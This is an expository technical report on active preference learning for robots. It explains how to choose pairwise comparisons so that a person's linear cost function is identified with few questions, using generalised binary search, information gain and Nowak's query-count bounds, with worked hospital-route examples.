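# Choosing pairwise comparisons to learn a person's cost function with few questions

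## What is being learned, and why does the choice of questions matter?

Active preference learning is a group of methods in which a computer program learns what a person wants by asking short questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. In the simplest version, every question shows two options and asks which one the person prefers. These methods assume that the person's preferences follow a numerical rule, even though the person could not write it down. The program tries to recover the rule, or enough of it to be useful, from a small number of answers.

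A robot carrying trays through a hospital ward can reach the same bed by many routes. Some are quick but bring it close to visitors, while others take longer and keep it out of everyone's way. A nurse cannot say how many minutes of delay she would accept to avoid one close pass, but if she sees two routes on a screen, she can usually say which she prefers. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, met the same difficulty with robot gestures. A planner can search for the best movement once it has a formula to minimise, but nobody can supply the formula. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, likewise ask non-expert users to rank movements and gestures.

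### Costs, features and candidates

A *cost function* gives each option a number, and the person prefers the option with the lower number. Much of the literature uses a reward function instead, where higher is better. The two differ only by a minus sign, and this report uses costs from here on.

To make the problem manageable, a designer picks some *features*, which are measurable properties of an option. For the routes these could be the travel time and the number of times the robot passes close to somebody. A *linear cost* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

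cost(route) = w₁ × minutes + w₂ × close passes

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, a route of 10 minutes with two close passes costs 16, and a route of 14 minutes with none costs 14, so a person with these weights prefers the slower route. The answer depends only on the *feature difference*, the first route's features minus the second's, which is (−4, 2). Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives −4 + 6 = +2, and a positive total means that the first route has the higher cost.

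The weights are unknown, so the learner works with a set of *candidates* (called "hypotheses" in the technical literature), each a cost function that might be the person's. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) treats a candidate as a function that takes a question and returns one of two answers. Two cost functions that give the same answer to every available question therefore count as one candidate, even if their formulas differ.

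A *comparison* is a question that shows two options and asks which the person prefers. Holladay and colleagues call it a test and the answer an observation. The *pool* is the fixed list of comparisons the learner can choose from; twenty recorded routes, for instance, give 190 pairs. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the learner assigns to the candidates before the first answer. A designer may intend it to describe what people are like. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta instead uses it to average the number of questions needed, since some candidates take more questions to identify than others. His argument doesn't require these weights to match how common each candidate is among real people.

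He averages the *query count*, the number of comparisons the learner asks for before it stops. The count can be stated as an average over the prior or for the worst case, the candidate that takes the most comparisons to identify.

### Why ask for comparisons at all?

Instead of comparing options, a person could show the robot what to do. Demonstrations are far more informative than comparisons, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) acknowledges, but they are harder to give. People struggle to demonstrate aggressive driving manoeuvres, for example, or the use of robot arms with many joints, as Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. People also often act differently from how they would like a machine to act, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

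Numerical scores seem more informative than comparisons, because a rating between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values instead of two, and sorting the ratings also produces the comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

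Direct comparison had a lower error than scoring in all seven tasks, and people finished it faster. The error was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. Evidently people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. Scores are also hard to calibrate, since one person's 70 is another's 85 and either person's scale may drift during an afternoon.

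These results may apply less well to preferences, because five of the seven tasks had a correct answer, which a preference does not. The two tasks closest to taste were rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search. For these, Shah and colleagues could measure only how often people disagreed with one another, and the advantage of comparing shrank to 2 and 5 percentage points. Some of that disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste rather than error. The time saving held up better, with a median of 251 seconds against 342 for the taglines and 105 against 185 for the images. The case for using comparisons to learn preferences is therefore stronger on ease than on accuracy. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a learner cannot waste many questions.

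### What the answers leave open

Suppose the nurse's true cost is one unit per minute plus three per close pass. Doubling both weights doubles the cost of every route but changes no preferences. Adding 50 to the cost of every route doesn't change them either. In general, if c is a cost function, a is a positive number and b is any number, then a × c + b and c imply the same answer to every comparison. Cubing all the costs also leaves the answers unchanged, as does any other transformation that preserves the order of the numbers. Error-free comparisons can therefore reveal only the order of the options, not how far apart their costs are.

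A learner that admits only linear costs can rule out the cube of a linear cost, which is generally not linear. Adding a constant also takes the cost outside the weighted sum, and the constant would cancel in the feature difference anyway. That leaves multiplication by a positive number, and the learner can fix the scale by convention, for example by setting w₁ = 1 if it is safe to assume that the nurse dislikes delay.

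The answers then reveal trade-offs. If the nurse prefers 14 minutes with no close pass to 10 minutes with two, one pass is worse for her than two minutes of delay. If she also prefers 10 minutes with one pass to 14 minutes with none, one pass is better for her than four minutes of delay. More comparisons can narrow this range, but the resulting number also depends on the assumption that the effects of minutes and passes add up. If the second pass bothers her much more than the first, no single number of minutes per pass can describe her preferences.

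*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out these limits for behaviour in which each step earns a reward and later rewards count for less. Even with unlimited data, error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, they cannot rule out any order-preserving change to the reward that keeps zero at zero.

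Knowing the order of the costs is enough for a robot that only has to pick the best route from a list, but it may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have costs of 1, 2 and 10 for one person and 1, 9 and 10 for another. Both people answer every comparison the same way. But if they can choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected cost of 5.5, the first person should take the middle outcome and the second should toss the coin. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons are not sufficient for computing the best behaviour in an environment that involves chance, whereas most of the other kinds of data they examine are.

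One solution is to have people compare gambles, which determines the total cost of a course of behaviour up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Mistakes can also provide this information. If people err more often when two options are close in cost, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error rate reveals how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of the errors and on repeating each comparison without limit.

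Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a related criticism of training language models on comparisons. They prove that no procedure that uses only such comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error while its rival improves the style of two other replies, so counting wins favours the rival by two to one. To address this, they asked people how much they would pay for each improvement and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Raters reported that this took roughly 6–10% more time per item.

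The theorem only covers comparisons between two replies to the *same* prompt, so no question makes anyone weigh the medical error against the style. With the routes, however, a single comparison can pit minutes against close passes, and if the cost is linear, the learner can then work out the rate at which the person trades one for the other. What comparisons can identify therefore depends on which options the learner may compare, as well as on the form of the cost.

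### Random questions and chosen ones

The simplest learner picks comparisons at random and fits a cost function to the answers. Many of those answers are redundant. If earlier answers show that the nurse considers one close pass worse than a two-minute delay, there is no need to ask whether she would accept two close passes to save three minutes.

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) measured how many questions are wasted when pairs are chosen at random. They place n objects at known points in d-dimensional space and assume that the person ranks them by distance from an ideal point unknown to the learner. Linear costs are a special case of this model. Their learner goes through the pairs in sequence and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. On average, it finds the full ranking with a number of questions proportional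 to d log n, while a learner that picks pairs at random has to ask about almost all of them. With 100 objects in a plane there are 4,950 pairs, and their formula implies that about 3,500 random questions give at best an even chance of determining the ranking.

Choosing which pairs to compare helps even without any geometry. According to *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015), recovering a ranking of n items takes on the order of n² comparisons if the pairs are random, but only n log n with an ordinary sorting algorithm. All these figures are for recovering the exact ranking, which is a demanding target. Random questions should do less badly when the learner needs only roughly the right weights.

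Whether choosing the questions reduces the number needed depends on the candidates and on the pool. Dasgupta gives an example at each extreme. Both involve labelling points rather than comparing options, but the search problem is the same. In the first, m points lie on a line and the learner must find where the labels switch from 0 to 1, which takes about log m questions with binary search. In the second, a known number of the m points have positive labels, and any combination of that size is possible. The order of the questions then makes no difference, and any learner needs at least m/8 of them on average.

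### Taking questions from a pool or building them

A learner that chooses its questions can select them from a fixed pool or construct new ones, for example by computing a pair of routes that no robot has ever driven. Freund, Seung and colleagues noted in the early 1990s that most work on learning by queries had taken the second approach. Constructing questions is appealing because a fixed pool may not contain the most useful comparison.

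Dasgupta has two objections to constructed questions. First, they can be unnatural and "therefore bewildering for a human to classify". For example, a program learning to read handwriting may construct a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7 and ask which digit it is. In theory the answer would be very informative, because the candidates disagree about that blur, but a person has no good answer to give. Second, questions from outside the range of ordinary cases may teach the learner little about ordinary cases.

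Neither objection rules out constructing questions. Sadigh and colleagues constructed driving manoeuvres for their questions and report that their learner approached the right reward function faster than versions that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. Both of Dasgupta's points were about labelling, and two complete driving manoeuvres are easier to make sense of than a blurred digit. But his first worry returns in another form when the two constructed options are so alike that the person cannot tell them apart. A pool of real options offers some protection against strange questions, but it can also contain pairs that are too similar to tell apart.

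### The aim, and where it comes from

In the talk on their method, Holladay and colleagues say they aim to learn the cost function "with the fewest number of tests to minimize user burden". Fewer questions take less of the person's time and attention. Their algorithm also lets the person decline to choose. The learner starts with a set of candidate cost functions, a prior over them and a pool of comparisons. It looks for a way to choose each comparison, given the answers so far, that minimises the expected number of queries.

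The problem is older than robots that ask for preferences. Statisticians who work on experimental design choose measurements by how much they expect to learn from them. Psychologists and market researchers have long collected pairwise comparisons to find out what people like, though Jamieson and Nowak note that time and expense often keep such studies very small. They also give a familiar example of the procedure, an eye test. There are millions of possible prescriptions, but an optician finds a good one by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times and repeating some questions in case the patient makes a mistake.

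In computer science, this problem is called building a decision tree. Each question is a fork, each answer is a branch, and each leaf holds one candidate. Identifying a candidate takes as many questions as there are forks on the path to its leaf, so a plan with few questions is a shallow tree.

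## How does an answer rule out candidates, and which comparison should come next?

Each candidate predicts that the nurse will choose the option it gives the lower cost. After the nurse answers, the learner removes every candidate that predicted the other option. The candidates that agree with all the answers so far are the *remaining set*, which researchers call the "version space".

Suppose the learner fixes w₁ = 1 and considers three values for w₂, the cost of a close pass: 1, 3 and 5. It shows the nurse a route of 10 minutes with two close passes and a route of 14 minutes with none. The second route costs 14 under all three candidates, while the first costs 12, 16 or 20, respectively. The candidate with w₂ = 1 predicts that she will choose the first route, and the other two predict the second. She chooses the second, which rules out w₂ = 1. The learner then offers a route of 10 minutes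 with one close pass against the same 14-minute route. The new route costs 13 if w₂ = 3 and 15 if w₂ = 5, so the two remaining candidates predict different choices. She chooses the new route, which leaves only w₂ = 3.

If the person's own cost function is among the candidates and every answer is correct, this procedure never removes it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, and also show that a single false answer removes the true candidate permanently. Their candidates can be neural networks, so elimination does not require a linear cost function. In the version of their method that assumes error-free answers, the learner collects a batch of answers and keeps a network only if it reproduces all of them.

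A comparison rules out no candidates if all the remaining ones predict the same answer. Xie and colleagues therefore ask about a pair only if at least two remaining candidates predict different answers, so that either answer rules out at least one. This requirement is weak, since a comparison can meet it and still rule out only one candidate out of thousands.

### A comparison as a cut through the weights

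With linear costs, elimination has a simple geometry. Draw a graph with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical one, so that every point is a candidate. The nurse's first comparison has the feature difference (−4, 2), so the answer that a candidate predicts depends only on the sign of

−4 × w₁ + 2 × w₂

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses the same test for rewards. The total is zero on the line w₂ = 2w₁, which passes through the origin. Candidates above the line predict that the person will choose the second route, and candidates below it predict the first. The line is perpendicular to the arrow from the origin to (−4, 2), because two vectors are perpendicular exactly when multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero.

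The nurse chose the second route, so the learner keeps the weights above the line. The comparison with one close pass has the feature difference (−4, 1), which gives the line w₂ = 4w₁, and after her answer to it the learner keeps only the weights below that line. The remaining weights form a wedge with its tip at the origin, between lines of slope 2 and 4. These slopes are the limits already found for her, two and four minutes of delay per close pass.

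With three features, the weights fill a three-dimensional space, and each comparison defines a plane through the origin, again at right angles to the feature difference. The answer keeps the weights on one side of the plane, a region that *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) calls a halfspace. After several answers, the remaining set is the region that all these halfspaces share, which is a cone with flat sides. The same holds for more than three features.

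All the planes pass through the origin because the scale of the weights doesn't affect which route a person prefers. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore limit the weight vector to a length of at most one, which excludes no possible preferences. The length of the feature difference doesn't affect the cut, so routes that differ by (−8, 4) give the same cut as routes that differ by (−4, 2). If answers are error-free, asking about both pairs wastes a question. A pool of 190 pairs may therefore contain far fewer than 190 different cuts.

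A fixed pool of comparisons also reduces infinitely many possible weights to a finite list of candidates. The planes for these comparisons divide the weight space into regions, and all weights within a region count as one candidate because they predict the same answer to every comparison in the pool. Dasgupta uses this reduction and notes that m comparisons produce at most on the order of m^d regions, where d measures how flexible the candidates are. For linear costs, d is the number of features.

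### Picking the most even split

According to *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the ideal question removes as many candidates as possible. But the number removed depends on the answer, which the learner doesn't have yet. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates, and one predicts that the person will choose the first option while seven predict the second. Choosing the first option removes seven candidates, but this happens only one time in eight. Otherwise the answer removes one, so the average is 1.75. A comparison that splits the candidates four against four always removes four.

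*Generalised binary search* always asks the comparison that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. Nowak writes it as a short loop:

1. For each comparison in the pool, count +1 for every remaining candidate that predicts the first option and −1 for every one that predicts the second. Add these up and ignore the sign of the total. The result is the comparison's score.
2. Ask the comparison with the lowest score.
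3. Remove every candidate that predicted a different answer from the one the person gave.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

A score of 0 means the k remaining candidates split evenly, and a score of k means they all agree, so the comparison is useless. A comparison with score s leaves at most (k + s)/2 candidates, so the one with the lowest score leaves the fewest in the worst case. As long as the pool distinguishes all the candidates, some comparison always removes at least one, so the loop must end.

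*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), a study of robot path planning, uses a less demanding rule. The learner groups together all the weights that lead to the same best path. It then shows the user the best path found so far, which is always a serious proposal, and one alternative computed from remaining weights in another group. Each answer removes at least one group, but the method isn't designed to remove half of what is left.

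### Eight candidates and three questions

The following example has routes with two features, minutes and risk points, and a single unknown number t:

cost = (1 − t) × minutes + t × risk

A person with t near 0 cares almost only about time, and one with t near 1 cares almost only about risk. The candidates are the eight values 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, ..., 15/16. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) studies a very similar problem. The cost of a robot's path is its travel time plus hidden penalties the user attaches to certain parts of the map, and the learner finds these penalties by showing the user different paths.

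Suppose one route is a minutes faster than another and b points riskier. The faster route saves (1 − t) × a and adds t × b, so the person prefers it when t × b is less than (1 − t) × a. Rearranging gives

t < a / (a + b)

Each comparison of this kind therefore sets a threshold for t. If the faster route saves two minutes but adds two risk points, the threshold is 1/2. If it saves one minute but adds three points, the threshold is 1/4. Seven pairs are enough to place a threshold in every gap between neighbouring candidates. The pool also contains an eighth pair, in which one route is both faster and safer.

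Let the person's true value be t = 5/16. The table gives each comparison's score before each of the three questions.

| Faster route | Threshold for t | Score before question 1 | Score before question 2 | Score before question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute faster, 7 points riskier | 2/16 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 minute faster, 3 points riskier | 4/16 | 4 | **0** | 2 |
| 3 minutes faster, 5 points riskier | 6/16 | 2 | 2 | **0** |
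| 2 minutes faster, 2 points riskier | 8/16 | **0** | 4 | 2 |
| 5 minutes faster, 3 points riskier | 10/16 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 minutes faster, 1 point riskier | 12/16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 minutes faster, 1 point riskier | 14/16 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 minutes faster, 1 point safer | none | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The learner first asks about the pair with the threshold at 8/16, where four candidates predict the faster route and four the safer one. The person chooses the faster route, which leaves 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. Four of the seven thresholds can no longer separate the candidates, because all four remaining candidates lie below them. The threshold at 4/16 has the lowest score, so the learner asks about that pair next. The person chooses the safer route, which leaves 5/16 and 7/16. The learner then asks about the pair with the threshold at 6/16, which separates these two, and the person chooses the faster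 route, which leaves 5/16.

In the last row, every candidate predicts that the person will choose the faster, safer route. This comparison's score always equals the number of candidates left, so generalised binary search never picks it while another comparison could rule out a candidate. A learner that draws pairs at random will sometimes pick it, and the answer will eliminate no candidates.

The eight candidates can also stand for a continuous range of t from 0 to 1. The seven thresholds divide that range into eight equal intervals, and each candidate is the midpoint of one. The three answers show that t lies between 4/16 and 6/16, so one risk point is worth between a third and three-fifths of a minute to this person. Narrowing this further would take new pairs with thresholds between 4/16 and 6/16, because none of the seven pairs has one there.

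Even splitting always finds t in three questions. Testing the seven thresholds in order from the lowest takes one question if t = 1/16, two if t = 3/16, and so on, up to seven for both 13/16 and 15/16, for an average of 4.375. Testing them in random order takes 5 questions on average, but skipping pairs whose answers follow from earlier ones reduces this to about 3.4. In this small problem, most of the saving over random order comes from avoiding redundant questions, and choosing the most even split adds a little more.

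Three questions are enough only because the learner chooses each one after seeing the previous answer. If it had to fix three thresholds in advance, they would divide the eight candidates into at most four groups. To be sure of identifying the right candidate with questions fixed in advance, it would have to ask all seven.

### Candidates with unequal weights

So far every candidate has counted equally. If the learner has a prior, it can divide the candidates by their total probability instead of their number. Jamieson, Erion and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 15*, give the procedure with only one change to the score. Each +1 or −1 is multiplied by the candidate's prior probability before the learner adds them up:

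score = | Σ P(h) × h(x) |

Here h is a candidate in the remaining set, P(h) is its prior probability, x is a comparison, and h(x) is the candidate's prediction, +1 or −1. The score is zero when the candidates that predict +1 have the same total probability as those that predict −1.

Karbasi, Ioannidis and Massoulié (2012), in *Comparison-Based Learning with Rank Nets*, apply this rule to a person looking for a particular picture in a database, such as a photograph of someone's face. Each picture in the database is a candidate. The system shows two pictures, and the person says which is more like the one she has in mind. Karbasi and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from how often people have looked for each picture.

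A prior can change which comparison should come next. Suppose half the nurses on a ward for frail patients have t = 15/16 and the other seven values are equally common among the rest. The comparison that divides the probability evenly is now the one at 14/16 rather than 8/16, because it separates 15/16 from the other seven candidates. If the nurse chooses the safer route, t must be 15/16 and the learner is finished after one question. Otherwise seven equally likely candidates remain, and identifying the right one takes two or three more questions. The average falls from 3 questions to about 2.4, but the worst case rises to 4.

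If the prior is wrong and all eight values are equally common, the same plan takes 3.5 questions on average, half a question more than a plan that ignores the prior. It still finds the right candidate, because with error-free answers a mistaken prior affects only the order of the questions, as long as it doesn't give the true candidate a probability of zero.

After each answer, the learner sets the probabilities of the eliminated candidates to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. The surviving candidates keep their relative probabilities because the answer was equally likely under each of them.

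### Why the most even split is also the most informative

Another way to choose a comparison is by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the cost function from one answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For equally likely candidates, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so eight candidates have 3 bits of entropy and four have 2. If a comparison divides eight candidates evenly, either answer leaves four, so the information gain is 1 bit.

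The one-against-seven split gives less information. One time in eight it leaves a single candidate and no uncertainty, and seven times in eight it leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 2.46 bits, a gain of 0.54 bits.

This is no coincidence. In general, the information gain is the uncertainty about the answer before asking, minus the average uncertainty about the answer that would be left if the learner knew the cost function. When people make no mistakes, the cost function determines the answer and the second part is zero. The gain is then just the uncertainty about the answer. If the candidates that predict the first option have a total probability of p, that is

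−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is largest at p = 1/2 and falls steadily on both sides. The score from generalised binary search, after rescaling, is the distance between p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 1/2 and rises on both sides. The two rules therefore rank all comparisons in the same order.

Dasgupta uses a third measure, the expected total probability of the candidates that an answer eliminates. If the two groups have probabilities p and 1 − p, this is 2p(1 − p), which is also largest when the split is even. For eight equally likely candidates, the three measures compare as follows.

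| Split | Score | Candidates removed on average | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 3.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A three-against-five split is nearly as informative as an even one, so the learner may lose very little if the pool has no even split. A one-against-seven split is much less informative.

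The measures agree on which comparison to ask now, but they change differently as answers come in. In the route example, the threshold at 4/16 is expected to remove three candidates at the start and two after the first answer, while its information gain rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Dasgupta proves that the total probability a comparison is expected to eliminate can never rise as the remaining set shrinks. He uses this measure instead of entropy because he needs that property to show how close the even-split rule comes to the best possible plan.

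The agreement also depends on error-free answers. If people sometimes choose the option they like less, some uncertainty about the answer remains even when the learner knows the cost function. The learner may then predict an even split only because the two options are too similar to tell apart, in which case the answer would teach it little.

### The computing cost of each question

To choose one question, the learner must compute each remaining candidate's prediction for every comparison in the pool. According to Nowak, the computation required is proportional to the number of candidates times the size of the pool. With eight candidates and 190 pairs of routes, that is 1,520 predictions, which a computer can finish without keeping the nurse waiting.

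The amount of computation grows quickly in larger problems. In the picture search, the n pictures are both the candidates and the items being compared, so there are about n² ordered pairs to score against up to n candidates. A database of 1,000 pictures needs about a billion predictions for the first question. Karbasi and colleagues found that generalised binary search asked very few questions in their simulations, but they say it requires too much computation for large databases. Their alternative picks a set of pictures spread across the database, finds which is closest to the target, and then repeats the process among that picture's neighbours. The work per question grows only slightly faster than the number of pictures, and the system can do most of it in advance.

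A learner that can construct its own comparisons has infinitely many to choose from, but it needs to score only one of each kind. Two comparisons are of the same kind if every candidate gives the same answer to both. In the route example, saving 9 minutes for 10 extra risk points puts the threshold at 9/19, which lies in the same gap between candidates as 1/2, so comparisons with these two thresholds are interchangeable. Nowak shows that for N linear rules in d dimensions, the number of kinds grows in proportion to N to the power d, which is manageable for two or three features but not for twenty. Without the linear structure, the number can be as high as 2 to the power N.

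*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a shortcut in which the learner fits a single function to the answers so far, then asks the person to compare the two options that this function scores most nearly equally. If the function lies near the middle of the set of remaining candidates, the plane for that comparison also passes near the middle, so the answer rules out roughly half of them. But if the function is also close to the person's true preferences, she has to choose between two options she likes almost equally.

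Another solution is to ask several questions before computing again. Bıyık and Sadigh prepare comparisons in batches of ten, so that the person doesn't have to wait after every answer. They accept that this increases the number of questions, since an answer can't influence the rest of its batch. The ten comparisons that are most useful individually may also be nearly identical, so Bıyık and Sadigh pick ones that differ from each other.

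### Two features, and three or more

With two features, generalised binary search becomes the ordinary binary search that finds a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so each candidate is a single number, such as t, and all the candidates can be put in order. Every comparison is a threshold that separates the lower candidates from the higher ones. (If the learner doesn't even know whether the person likes or dislikes a feature, the possible directions form a full circle, but the first answer cuts it to a half-circle and the rest can be put in order.)

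This order also ensures that the pool contains a good question. Only a threshold between two neighbouring candidates can tell them apart, so a pool that can identify all eight values of t must have a threshold in each of the seven gaps, including the middle one. The remaining candidates are always an unbroken run, so after every answer the pool still has a threshold in their middle gap.

A third feature removes this guarantee. Suppose the routes also differ in noise and the three weights add up to one. Each candidate is now a point in a triangle, and each comparison splits the triangle along a straight line. No single order of the points works for every line, since lines in different directions sort them differently. Nowak notes that there may be no comparison that divides such candidates in half.

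A small case shows how the even split can disappear. Take six candidates whose weights for minutes, risk and noise are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in every possible order. In the triangle they form the corners of a hexagon. Suppose one comparison in the pool is between two routes of which the first is 5 minutes faster, 1 point less risky and 3 points noisier. For the candidate with weights 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, the first route costs more by

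(−5 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 6 = 1/3

and this candidate predicts the second route. For each of the other five the total is negative, so they all predict the first. The line for this comparison cuts off just one corner of the hexagon. Rearranging the numbers −5, −1 and 3 among the three features gives five more comparisons, one for each remaining corner.

These six comparisons can together identify every candidate, but none splits the six candidates more evenly than one against five. Each answer therefore removes only one candidate, unless the comparison happens to single out the right one. The learner needs 3.3 questions on average and 5 at worst, whatever order it chooses. With a pool of three simpler comparisons, each trading one unit of one feature for one unit of another, the first question divides the candidates three against three. The learner then needs 2.7 questions in total on average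 and never more than 3.

The same construction works for a polygon with any number of corners. Dasgupta proves the corresponding result for points on a circle that are labelled by which side of a straight line they fall on. Some of these labellings cannot be identified without asking about every point. A line in the plane is described by three numbers, two for its direction and one for its position, so the problem is equivalent to finding three weights. Jamieson and colleagues contrast this with the one-dimensional case, where the label of one point also settles the labels of all the points on one side of it. On a circle, the last point's label may still be unknown after all the others have been labelled.

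A learner that can construct its own comparisons avoids this trap in the hexagon case. It can slide a line across the triangle, at an angle that passes the candidates one at a time, and stop when half of them are on each side. A comparison whose feature difference is perpendicular to the corresponding plane then splits the candidates evenly. But a building may not have two routes with that feature difference.

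## How many comparisons are needed?

Splitting the candidates evenly identified one of eight values of t in three questions, but the six candidates in the hexagon took up to five. The number of questions depends on which comparisons the pool contains as well as on the number of candidates. Below, we assume that the person answers every comparison correctly and that her cost function is one of the candidates.

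### The fewest questions any learner can need

Suppose a learner always stops after at most q questions. Each question has two possible answers, so the learner can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers. Its conclusion depends only on that sequence, so it can reach at most 2^q different conclusions. A learner that must be able to identify any of N candidates therefore needs 2^q to be at least N, or

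q ≥ log₂ N

For 1,000 candidates, nine questions are too few, because nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 candidates, but ten may be enough. A million candidates need at least 20. These limits depend only on the number of possible answer sequences, so they hold however the questions are chosen, even if the learner can construct any comparison.

Using a finer grid of candidates adds few questions because the logarithm grows slowly. With three features and the scale fixed, two weights are free. If each can take 32 values, there are 1,024 candidates and the bound is ten questions. Doubling the number of values for each weight gives 4,096 candidates but raises the bound by only two questions.

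If all candidates are equally likely, log₂ N is also a lower bound on the average number of questions. With an uneven prior, the lower bound is the entropy of the prior. On the ward for frail patients, where half the nurses had t = 15/16, the entropy is 2.40 bits. The plan described for that ward takes 2.43 questions on average, so no other plan could do noticeably better. For the picture search, Karbasi and colleagues prove that the average number of questions their method needs is proportional to the entropy, with a factor that depends on how the pictures are spread out.

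At the other extreme, N − 1 questions always suffice if the pool has a comparison to separate any two candidates, because some comparison always removes at least one candidate. For 1,000 candidates, the worst case could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 999 questions.

### When a nearly even split must exist

Nowak gives two conditions that keep the number of comparisons in generalised binary search close to the lower bound. He first groups the comparisons into *cells*, so that each candidate predicts the same answer for every comparison in a cell.

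Two cells are *k-neighbors* if at most k candidates predict different answers for them. The problem is *k-neighborly* if a chain of k-neighbors connects every pair of cells. In the example with eight values of t, moving the threshold from one gap to the next changes only one candidate's prediction, so that problem is 1-neighborly.

The other condition uses the *coherence parameter*, c*. Imagine that the learner draws comparisons at random, with whatever probabilities it likes. For each candidate, count +1 when it predicts the first option and −1 when it predicts the second, and take the average over the draws. An average near 0 means that the candidate predicts both answers about equally often. An average near +1 or −1 means that it nearly always predicts the same one. The learner sets the probabilities so that the most lopsided candidate is as balanced as possible, and c* is the size of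 that candidate's average:

c* = min over P of max over h of | Σ P(A) × h(A) |

Here P(A) is the probability of drawing a comparison from cell A, and h(A) is candidate h's prediction there.

Nowak's lemma combines the two conditions. Suppose r candidates remain, and let c be any positive number below 1 that is at least c*. Then one of two things is true:

- some comparison has a score of at most c × r, which is a nearly even split if c is small; or
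- few candidates are left, specifically r < k/c.

The explanation uses each comparison's signed total, whose absolute value is the score. If the learner draws comparisons with the probabilities behind c*, each candidate's average prediction lies between −c and c. The average signed total therefore lies between −c × r and c × r.

Now suppose that no comparison has a score of c × r or less. Every signed total is then either above c × r or below −c × r. The totals can't all be on the same side, because their average would be too. So there is at least one comparison of each kind, and a chain of k-neighbours connects them. At some step, the total must fall from above c × r to below −c × r, which is a fall of more than 2 × c × r. But a single step changes at most k predictions, and each change moves the total by 2, so the fall is at most 2k. Hence c × r < k, which is the second case of the lemma.

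The bound on the number of questions follows by checking how much each answer removes. In the first case, an answer leaves at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the candidates. In the second, the learner can still remove at least one candidate out of fewer than k/c, which leaves less than a fraction 1 − c/k. These two fractions are equal when c = k/(k + 2), and both are then (k + 1)/(k + 2). If c* is larger than k/(k + 2), the learner has to use c = c* instead, and the first fraction is the larger one. Each answer therefore leaves at most a fraction

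L = max{ (1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2) }

of the candidates. After q questions at most N × L^q remain, so generalised binary search finishes within

log N / log(1/L)

questions, rounded up. The learner doesn't need to know c* or k, because they appear only in the guarantee. For 1,000 candidates and c* = 0, the bound depends on k as follows.

| k | L | Questions at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 18 |
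| 2 | 3/4 | 25 |
| 5 | 6/7 | 45 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 80 |
| 50 | 51/52 | 356 |

### Linear costs with any comparison allowed

If the costs are linear and the learner can ask about any feature difference, the coherence parameter is zero. Showing the same pair of routes in the other order changes the feature difference from (−4, 2) to (4, −2), so a candidate that predicts the first option for one predicts the second for the other. Drawing each with probability 1/2 therefore gives every candidate an average prediction of 0. This works for any feature difference that leaves no candidate indifferent.

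The problem is also 1-neighborly. Imagine changing the feature difference gradually from one comparison to another. A candidate's prediction flips only when the feature difference crosses that candidate's own plane, where both options cost the same. Two different candidates have different planes unless their weights are exact opposites, and a path can avoid the places where two planes meet, so the predictions flip one at a time. (If two candidates with opposite weights both remain, their flips cancel in the signed total, and Nowak counts them as one.)

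With c* = 0 and k = 1, L is 2/3. For 1,000 candidates, the theorem guarantees at most 18 questions, and the lower bound is 10. The number of features affects this result only if it changes the number of candidates.

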